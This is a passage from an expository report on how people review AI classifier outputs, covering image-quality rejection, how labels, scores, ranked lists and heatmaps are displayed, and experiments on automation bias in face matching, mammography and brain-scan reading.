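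Suppose the matcher misses 200 of 10,000 such comparisons, or 2%, and the testers discard the 500 with the lowest quality scores. If the score were useless, those 500 would contain about 10 of the misses, and the miss rate would stay at 2%. If they instead contain 120 of the misses, the rate falls to 80 in 9,500, or 0.84%. This is the same calculation as selective risk, with a quality score in place of a confidence score.

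In the September 2025 results, the best software depended on the type of photograph and the share that testers removed. Daon had the lowest miss rate in matching border-entry photographs to visa photographs when testers removed the worst 5%, and Fraunhofer IGD led when they removed 1%. Pixel Solutions did best on kiosk photographs. Some programs submitted in 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories, so progress has been fairly slow.

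A police force should be careful about relying on these rankings. A sensible check might reject most stills from shop cameras, instead of 5%. The reported results also count only missed matches, so a force whose searches always return a list of faces would need to test whether rejecting low-scoring probe images also reduces wrong candidates.

### Who pays for a rejected image

An average rejection rate can hide large differences between clinics. If the Temple rates applied to patients, a primary care site that screened 1,000 people would need another way to screen 425 of them, and an eye clinic would need one for 145. The eye clinic also has specialists on site. At Temple, the primary care sites produced more unusable photographs, and their patients were also less likely to have follow-up appointments (58%, against 80%).

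Some patients are also more likely than others to have their images rejected. In the Danish study, those with ungradable images were on average about three years older than the whole group. In the Indian study, 21 of the 50 ungradable eyes had cataracts. A rejected image can therefore be a sign of illness, and a program that treats it as missing data may overlook people who need care. The Mexican software flags a possible clouding of the eye if a patient is at least 60, reports blurry vision and has no image that passes the quality check. Programs should also compare rejection rates across cameras and ethnic groups. Retinal Physician describes a score for the pigmentation of the retina that could help, since retinas vary a lot within each ethnic group.

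Referral is an unreliable safeguard when travel is difficult. Duggal and colleagues tried to follow up 64 patients whom the program had referred and reached 28. Only 9 of those 28 had followed the advice, and 5 of the 9 went to facilities without eye care services. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. These patients were referred for suspected disease, and people whose only problem was a bad photograph might be even less willing to go. In a randomized trial of young people with diabetes, cited by Retinal Physician, everyone offered AI screening at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider.

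It is usually better to get a usable image during the first visit. The Indian program set up a room with sealed windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen. Krogh and colleagues suggest eye drops for patients whose pupils stay too small. A clinic can also have a specialist review the image before referring the patient, as the Thai researchers did, although the choice of reviewer matters.

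When none of this is available, staff have good reasons to get around the check. A nurse with a full waiting room may retake a photograph until the software accepts it. If the check wrongly passes 10% of bad images, and each attempt is independent, three attempts give a 27% chance that a bad image gets through. Editing is worse, because it can raise the quality score without adding any detail. For example, a police technician can meet a minimum size for faces by enlarging a small one. Managers can also lower the threshold, which shortens the line but gives more patients a wrong label.

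The check is sometimes too strict and the nurse is right to override it, so overrides should not be banned outright. A safer rule would let staff override a rejection but send the original image to a specialist instead of giving it an automatic label. Police searches need a similar rule for poor probe images, like the one in the Williams case.

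## How labels and scores are shown to users

Designers can show a system's label alone or add a score, a ranked list, a highlighted area, several possible labels or the system's overall accuracy. Most experiments on these choices use face matching. People usually do better with an accurate system's help than without it, but none of the displays in these experiments reliably helped them notice a wrong label.

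### A bare label

A label such as "match" or "gun" is quick to read and gives the reviewer something definite to check, but it doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a pair of photographs that scores 0.51 gets the same "match" label as a pair that scores 0.99.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) measured how much such a label helps. In each of five experiments, people judged 84 pairs of photographs without help, then 84 more with a label on the screen such as "Computer says: same". The instructions asked them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. The labels came from a real face matcher that had made no mistakes on these photographs, so the researchers introduced errors, mostly by reversing its labels on the pairs closest to its threshold.

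| What people saw | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system | Accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, with accuracy stated | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Label and similarity score, with accuracy stated | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Label, with accuracy stated | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Label, described as right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Label, with accuracy stated | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
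| Label, described as right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |

An accurate system raised people's accuracy by about 7 to 10 points, but they would have done even better by copying every label. They overruled many right labels and accepted some wrong ones. In the fifth experiment, one group used a system that made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Seeing the wrong label still lowered accuracy on those pairs.

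The system with 55% accuracy did no measurable harm, which Carragher and Hancock take as a sign that people did not follow it uncritically. Alternatively, its 46 right labels may have helped about as much as its 38 wrong ones hurt.

### A label with a score

A reviewer can use a score to tell a strong match from a weak one only if they know what counts as strong for that software. A technical expert's statement published by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defense lawyers, describes some police displays that show a percentage, such as "Match 96.03%", some that show a whole number with no stated maximum, and others that show no score.

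In Carragher and Hancock's experiment with scores, people saw lines such as "Computer says: 0.75 (same)" and knew that the threshold was 0.50. The system's two wrong labels had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any others, so a participant who distrusted borderline scores could have caught both. Accuracy was 3 percentage points higher than in the experiment without scores, but the improvement over working alone did not differ significantly between the two experiments. Because only two of the 84 labels were wrong, catching both would have added 2.4 percentage points, so overall accuracy could not show much about whether scores help people find errors.

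*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Participants compared two men's faces and saw "match" in green or "mismatch" in red. The labels came from FaceNet, an openly available face matcher that was right on about 93% of the pairs.

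The third experiment tested similarity scores. Seventy-five people judged 160 pairs, half with only a label and half with a label and a similarity percentage. They answered on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match". The percentages raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and only pairs with correct labels benefited. When the label was wrong, people did slightly worse with a percentage, though this could be due to chance. People also gave more "definite" answers when they saw percentages. With or without percentages, accuracy was 29 points lower when the label was wrong than when it was correct.

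Most of the wrong labels had scores near the threshold, so people could have used the percentages to spot them, but the percentages were hard to interpret. The researchers calculated similarity by subtracting the software's measure of distance from 100%, which put the threshold at 60%. A pair at 62% was a borderline "match" and a pair at 58% a borderline "mismatch", yet both numbers look like moderate similarity. Each person saw only six wrong labels with percentages and six without, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from showing them.

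Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people were equally accurate whether they saw only a score or only a label, but those who saw only a label leaned toward answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score alone prompts people to weigh the evidence, while a score next to a label makes the label more convincing. This explanation is plausible, but the system in Mueller's experiment was always right, so the result cannot show whether a score helps people reject a wrong label.

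### When most labels are wrong

In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs show different people, but impostors are rare at a passport desk. Kokje and colleagues therefore varied the share of mismatches in their second experiment, which had 78 participants and used blocks of 40 pairs. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block, and the researchers did not tell participants the percentage.

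Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. They were worse at judging mismatches than matches at every frequency. The block with the fewest mismatches had only two, one of which had a wrong label, so the result depends heavily on a few faces. It is weak evidence of how well an officer would perform who might meet one impostor in hundreds of travelers.

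Gun alerts pose the opposite problem, since most of the labels that reach a reviewer may be wrong. A display that makes people follow the software more closely improves accuracy in a laboratory where 93% of labels are right, but it could reduce accuracy in a school. Suppose a new display raises the share of right labels that reviewers accept from 90% to 95%, and lowers the share of wrong labels that they reject from 70% to 65%:

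| | Right labels | Wrong labels | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 93 | 7 | 89% | 93% |
| School | 9 | 100 | 72% | 67% |

The school's reviewers would accept about 11 more false alarms for each additional real gun they identified. The school might be willing to make that trade, but it should be told about it explicitly, not just that the display "improves accuracy".

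### A statement of overall accuracy

Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure, and a system can show that figure to its users. The figure is an average over a past test. It doesn't show how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives, how accuracy changes with image quality, or how rare real cases are. A guard who saw "99.9% accurate" beside the word "gun" could easily conclude that the alert was almost certainly real, although in the earlier example only 8% of such a detector's alerts were right.

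Kokje and colleagues tested such statements in their first experiment. Ninety-four people judged four blocks of 48 pairs, including one block without help. In the other three blocks, they saw labels along with a statement that the system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The statements were fictitious, because FaceNet supplied the labels in all three blocks and was right about 93% of the time.

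The three blocks with labels did not differ significantly from one another, although the paper's abstract highlights that people did best on average when the accuracy was unknown. People did clearly better than with no help in the 95% and unknown conditions, but the improvement in the 70% condition fell just short of significance. They tended to accept more wrong labels when they believed the system was 95% accurate, and to reject more right ones when they believed it was 70% accurate, but these differences could also be due to chance. People were 19 points less accurate on pairs with wrong labels, and did worse on those pairs than they had without any help.

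Carragher and Hancock disclosed true accuracy figures and also found no significant effect of disclosure. With the 92.9% accurate system, people improved by 7.4 points when they were told its accuracy and by 7.0 when they were told only that it was right on "most" pairs. Participants may have estimated the system's accuracy from the easy pairs. That would be much harder for someone reviewing blurred surveillance stills, or for a police officer who never learns which matches were right.

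A high accuracy figure may also increase trust, which can improve or worsen people's decisions. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reanalyzed data from 101 people who had used the 97.6% accurate system. Those who said afterward that they would choose a computer's help over a person's had improved by 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 for the others. Trust helped because nearly every label was right. The same trust in a detector whose alerts are mostly wrong would lead to more false alarms.

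These experiments give no reason to expect that showing reviewers an overall accuracy figure on screen will help them judge an individual case. Agencies still have good reasons to publish such figures, for example so that buyers and courts can examine them.

### A ranked candidate list

A ranked list saves the reviewer from searching the whole gallery. But one face always comes first, even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. The order of the candidates also does not show how far apart their scores are. The top two faces might score 0.90 and 0.40, or 0.41 and 0.40, and a list without scores would look the same in both cases.

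The New York Police Department's facial recognition system produces lists of 200 or more candidates, according to NACDL. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications than shorter lists. Both experienced reviewers and beginners did worse, took longer and felt less confident. Response times suggested that people who recognized the right face did so quickly, while those who searched without success often ended up guessing.

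A shorter list reduces this problem but may leave out the right person. This rarely happens with sharp photographs, but the right person may rank much lower when the probe image is poor. An agency that shortens its lists should therefore test on its own images how often the right person is left out.

Even short lists of possible matches are difficult to review. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs and showed reviewers the results in lists of eight faces. Half the lists contained the person being searched for. Reviewers had 18 seconds for each list.

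| Reviewers | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who used the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, but would have missed every fraud. Carragher and Hancock report that participants correctly rejected only 45% of the lists that did not contain the person, so they picked a stranger from more than half.

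White and colleagues shuffled the faces, so their results do not show whether rank influences people. The best evidence on rank comes from a study of fingerprint examiners. Dror and Wertheim gave 23 examiners thousands of computer-generated lists during their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was. Some wrongly matched the first print when the correct one was further down the list.

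Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how scores shown with a list of faces affect people's judgments. They showed 149 people a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, people gave the candidate with the highest score an average of 4.2 and the one with the lowest score 3.2. But the scores did not affect whom they chose, and each candidate received about a third of the identifications.

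More worryingly, 74% of participants identified someone, even though the researchers had chosen three lookalikes and had not included the robber. Participants could have chosen "none of them" on the screen.

Personal details had a stronger effect than scores. In a second task, the screen randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as having served in the military. Among people who identified someone, 51% chose the candidate with similar crimes. The comparison is uncertain because the two tasks used different faces, White men in the first and Black men in the second. Many participants were also inattentive, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six statements about what they had seen.

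For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka propose leaving out personal details, hiding scores, shuffling the candidates, and reminding reviewers that the person they are looking for may not be on the list. These ideas come largely from research on fingerprints and eyewitness lineups, and in their own experiment they did not test whether any of them reduces errors in face searches. Shuffling 200 faces would also remove the ranking, which is the most useful thing the software provides, so shuffling makes more sense for short lists. If an agency hides the scores from reviewers, the software can still use them to apply a threshold.

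### A highlighted region

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output. If the classifier labels an X-ray "fracture" and the color covers the wrong bone, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the label. But the heatmap does not show what the classifier detected in the colored area, and the label can be wrong even when the right area is colored.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each was assigned three of 21 X-ray examinations of the fingers, hand, arm or elbow. They judged the X-rays first without AI feedback, then with the software's heatmap, and finally with its label and a confidence percentage. The software had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

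| Cases | No help | After the heatmap | After the label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Software right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Software wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap did not help overall, and it significantly lowered accuracy on X-rays that showed an abnormality. The drop was 4 or 8 points, depending on which of the paper's two sets of averages is used. Students' accuracy fell more than that of qualified radiographers. The label and percentage then raised accuracy when the software was right and lowered it a little further when the software was wrong. In one case the software was 99.3% confident in a wrong answer about an X-ray that showed an abnormality.

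The experiment does not establish that labels are better than heatmaps. Participants always saw the heatmap first, so by the time they saw the label they had looked at the images several times. The label also came with a percentage, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. Finally, accuracy without help was close to chance, perhaps because 43% of participants used mobile phones and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation.

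A box around a suspected gun is simpler than a heatmap. It directs a guard to an object to inspect, and an enlarged view can help if the original frame contains enough detail. The X-ray results do not show whether such a box helps guards or makes a harmless object such as an umbrella look more suspicious. A school could test this by showing guards the same footage with and without boxes.

### A set of possible labels

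A doctor who sees a prediction set such as "eczema or psoriasis" knows which alternatives to consider, and a long list is a sign of uncertainty. The set usually doesn't show which label is more likely, and it may leave out the right one.

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets in a randomized trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). People were more accurate with sets that grew or shrank with the classifier's uncertainty than with fixed-size sets that contained the right label equally often. The changing size apparently gave them useful information about how difficult each case was.

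In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compared prediction sets with showing people the classifier's single best label or a fixed number of its top labels. On easy images, people did no better with the sets than with these more familiar displays, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike the classifier's training data, particularly when the sets were small. This is encouraging for degraded images, but a clinician deciding on treatment may use a set differently from someone labeling everyday objects.

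Sets are also much less useful when there are only two labels. A gun detector can return "gun", "no gun", both or neither. A guard who sees "gun or no gun" learns only that the software could not rule out either label, and a plain message saying so would be easier to understand.

### What to show instead

Reviewers need information about the particular label they are checking, and most ways of providing it are still proposals. For example, the screen could show the result of an image quality check next to the original image, such as "18 pixels between the eyes, below this system's minimum". None of the experiments above tested such a message, and telling reviewers that the quality is good might make them more likely to believe a wrong label.

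Error rates for comparable images would be more informative than overall accuracy. A school's screen might show "Of the last 200 alerts from outdoor cameras after dark, 9 showed a weapon." This figure reflects the camera, the lighting and the base rate, and a guard can understand it without knowing statistics. The experiments on disclosure tested only overall accuracy, so the benefit of a more specific figure is unproven. Guards who read every night that most alerts are false might also begin to dismiss them all. The school would need reliable records of past alerts to calculate the figure.

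Tests with users give little reason to show a bare numerical score such as "62%". A display could instead show "borderline" when a score is close to the threshold, along with how often similar labels have been wrong. Kokje and colleagues go further and suggest leaving uncertain cases to people, because the software's errors clustered near its threshold. They did not test this, and it would not address errors that the software makes with high confidence.

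Researchers have done some testing of a visible "no reliable label" message. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people face pairs with labels that were right 60% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and "unresolved" for the remaining 20%. According to Carragher and Hancock, people did best with right labels and less well with wrong or unresolved ones. The experiment did not measure how well people did without help, so it doesn't show whether the "unresolved" label made them worse. People who saw it may only have missed the benefit of a right label.

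The control groups in Carragher and Hancock's experiments support that reading. They saw "Computer says: offline" beside every pair in the second half, and their accuracy stayed within about one point of its first-half level. So a message that the software had no answer did not seem to disturb people's judgment when they had two clear photographs to compare. A guard who sees "image too dark on camera 14" has no such photographs and must go and look. These experiments cannot show whether the guard would still go after seeing that message every night for a month.

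## How reviewers respond to wrong labels

In experiments, reviewers caught many of the classifier's errors. But they also accepted wrong labels on images they would have judged correctly on their own, and they overlooked things the software had not flagged. How often reviewers make these mistakes in daily work is much less certain, because most experiments included far more classifier errors than a working system would make.

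### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of the problem. They describe two kinds of error that result from it:

- An **error of commission** is acting on a false label without checking it, such as sending officers to a student because a screen shows "gun".
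- An **error of omission** is failing to act because the software raised no alert, such as passing over a visible tumor that has no box around it.

A reviewer who accepts a wrong label may be reasonably relying on a system that is usually right, rather than showing automation bias. Suppose a reviewer is 75% accurate at judging whether two faces match, and the software is 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, the software is right in about 86% of their disagreements (0.95 × 0.25 against 0.05 × 0.75). A reviewer who always deferred to the software would be wrong 5% of the time, compared with 25% for one who never did.

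The same habit of giving way to the software would work badly with the gun detector from the earlier example, where only 9 of 109 alerts showed a gun. A guard who was right 75% of the time would call about 77 of those alerts harmless and be right about 75 of them, so giving way would be a mistake in 97% of disagreements. The school might still want someone to look again at all 77, since missing a gun is much worse than a false alarm.

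Romeo and Conti call reliance appropriate when people rely on a system where it is accurate and not where it is inaccurate. Nobody can fully meet this standard, because reviewers don't know in advance which labels are wrong. Researchers can still tell whether a wrong label misled people by checking whether they made worse decisions about the same image with the label than without one, though not every experiment made this comparison.

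### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

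| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In a clinic, this could mean more healthy women called back for further tests.

These differences are very large, but they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how much the wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with no suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and the right ones raised it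 by 40. A wrong category also doesn't always change a patient's care, because neighboring categories can lead to the same follow-up.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives further reasons not to apply these percentages to clinics. The system was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use. At that error rate, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of all the test mammograms correctly. If 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded the same way, they would have rated about 77% correctly.

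The high error rate may have made each wrong suggestion less persuasive than it would be at work. People may become more careful after noticing several strange suggestions in an afternoon, but may stop checking software that has been right for weeks. Romeo and Conti report that people often fail to evaluate a system's output critically when they think the system is highly reliable.

Planted errors can also differ from real ones. Real classifiers tend to fail on difficult images, which the reviewer may also struggle with, but an experimenter can attach a wrong label to an easy image. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can follow bad advice, but it cannot show how often they do so in a screening program.

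Similar results exist for other medical images. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved people's overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

### Real false alarms in brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied real mistakes made by commercial software. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and kill. Nine radiologists examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In 10 of the scans, the software had wrongly marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

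The table shows how often the radiologists rated these harmless features as "certainly not" an aneurysm:

| Radiologists | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the least experienced group changed its ratings significantly. With the software, these three radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false alarms, compared with 9 without it.

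The same three people gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. Across all nine radiologists, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97%, and the share of patients correctly cleared stayed at 79%. The average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital could reasonably want this software even though it misleads junior staff on some scans.

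Each row of the table depends on three people and 10 scans, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. Kim and colleagues also encouraged the radiologists to trust the software by showing them five correct findings beforehand and telling them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

Some radiologists deferred to the AI for reasons that had little to do with misreading the image. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another pointed out that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI result, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to explain why.

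### What the software does not flag

Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study trusted that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Yan Chen and colleagues used eye tracking to test what happens when software does miss something, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 cases on their own and then, six weeks later, with commercial software.

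In 14 cases, the software had missed a cancer. Readers had a median sensitivity of 71% for these cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they used the software. The cancers were just as visible the second time, so the missing marks seem to have led readers to dismiss what they would otherwise have noticed.

The eye-tracking cameras recorded only small changes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. Changes of 4% to 6% probably can't explain such a large drop in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at many of the tumors and assumed they were harmless because the software hadn't marked them.

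False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On 14 cases where the software marked something harmless, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% with the software. In one example, six of the ten readers marked a normal mammogram as suspicious on their own, but only two did with the software, even though it marked three areas. It gave those areas suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

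This was a pilot study with ten people, and nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the software had missed, far more than a screening program would have. But the readers examined every image. A school's gun detector sends nothing to the reviewer when it misses a gun, so the reviewer cannot correct the error.

### A label changes the reviewer's threshold

A label might mislead people by drawing their attention away from the image, or by changing how much similarity they require to accept a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested these explanations with 376 volunteers. They left out 33 who misjudged photographs of celebrities. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the two were different people to certain that they were the same person.

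Some volunteers saw no labels. Others saw "same person" or "different people" next to each pair, supposedly from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite label.

| Label | Same person: judged "same" | Different people: judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

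The "same person" label led to more correct matches and more false ones, just as lowering a classifier's threshold does. The volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, measured as *d′*, did not change significantly. It was 1.39 with no label, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people". Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels moved people's threshold for accepting a match rather than distracting them from the faces.

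The effect was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, averaging 0.39 of a point on the scale. In a police search, however, every face on the candidate list is labeled a possible match. If these labels affect analysts in the same way, they all make analysts more likely to accept a face as a match.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) came to the more optimistic conclusion that people relied strategically on the guidance they were given. They asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and gave guidance that was wrong half the time. They based their conclusion on the finding that people agreed with about 13 more of the 40 right suggestions than of the 40 wrong ones.

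That conclusion does not follow, because someone who ignored the guidance completely would show an even larger difference. In an earlier experiment, people without guidance classified the chosen faces correctly about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, someone ignoring the guidance would agree with about 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. The actual averages were about 30 and 17, so the wrong suggestions seem to have changed more answers than the right ones did. The comparison is rough because it involves two different groups of people.

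Among people who received AI guidance, those with more favorable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Trust in other people made no such difference for those who received guidance from humans.

### Wrong advice from machines and from people

Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow an earlier opinion. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, 18% of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify a face, and only 8% said this about computers. But labels from both sources influenced the volunteers equally. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

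Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did find a difference, in an experiment on schoolwork instead of images. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed an exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an algorithm. A list next to it showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out a fair mark. This was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

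When teachers saw a harsh mark of 5, their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22% of the average distance when the mark came from a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, its source made no significant difference.

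The algorithm's extra influence was small compared with the influence of seeing any mark. The harsh 5 was three points too low, and teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had given the mark.

It is not clear why the harsh mark was more persuasive when it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as competent. But teachers in their study rated human graders as more able than algorithms, for both harsh and lenient marks. The teachers were asked for these opinions after they had chosen their marks, so their answers may partly be justifications of those choices.

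Familiarity with technology did not protect the teachers. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given ordinary advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

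### Second readers who doubted the software

In many breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what happens when software replaces the first radiologist. They used mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers among them. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could accept, reject or add to the first reader's marks. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was the software or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which.

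The radiologists doing the second reading were more skeptical of the software. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the software, mainly because the radiologists rejected its false alarms. They also made better decisions when they knew who or what had done the first reading.

| First reader | Accuracy of the first reader | Accuracy of the final decision |
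|---|---|---|
| Software | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The software found about as many cancers as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. The second readers improved on the software's readings much more than on their colleagues', but the final decisions were still worse because the software had made so many more errors. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in a normal screening population, using the software first would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 women instead of 168.

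Skepticism also led to errors. In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the software had correctly marked. No second reader dismissed a cancer that another radiologist had marked.

These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because a reviewer can overturn more of a machine's errors than another person's and still accept many of both. The second readers corrected 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms and 20 of their 52 missed cancers, leaving more than half of the errors uncorrected.

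The radiologists may have been more skeptical than they would be at work. They had received a summary of the software's accuracy and common failures, and a large share of the women had cancer, which Sossavi and colleagues think could have made the radiologists more vigilant. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which radiologists in screening programs usually have.

How easily people can check a label also seems to affect whether they reject a wrong one. The second readers rejected 63% of the software's marks on large harmless calcium deposits, which look familiar, but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses. Romeo and Conti likewise report that people overtrust automation more often when its output is hard to verify.

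### When neither the software nor the reviewer can see

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. People judged 30 pairs of faces. For each pair, they answered first, then saw the software's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers reversed some of the software's scores to make versions with 95%, 50% and 5% accuracy. Each figure in the table is an average for 20 people:

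| Face pairs and software | Accuracy before the suggestion | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, 95% accurate | 71% | 80% |
| Ordinary pairs, 5% accurate | 64% | 61% |
| Hard pairs, 95% accurate | 58% | 65% |
| Hard pairs, 5% accurate | 54% | 38% |

When the software was nearly always wrong, people judging ordinary pairs of photographs mostly kept their own answers, but the same software lowered accuracy by 16 points on hard pairs. People with ordinary pairs found the more accurate software more useful, while those with hard pairs rated good and bad software about the same. They apparently could not see enough in the photographs to tell which suggestions were wrong.

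Poor image quality can put a reviewer in the same position. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, 100 untrained people had 15 seconds to decide whether a sharp photograph and a low-resolution one showed the same man. The researchers gave the same pairs to ArcFace, the face matcher used in several of the blur experiments.

| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | People's certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
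|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The researchers scored certainty as 100% for "yes" and "no", 50% for "probably" answers and zero for "unsure". From 30 pixels down to 10, accuracy fell by more than 15 points, but certainty fell by only about 2. People also decided faster on the worst images, taking 4.5 seconds on average instead of 5.8. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether an image was good enough to judge.

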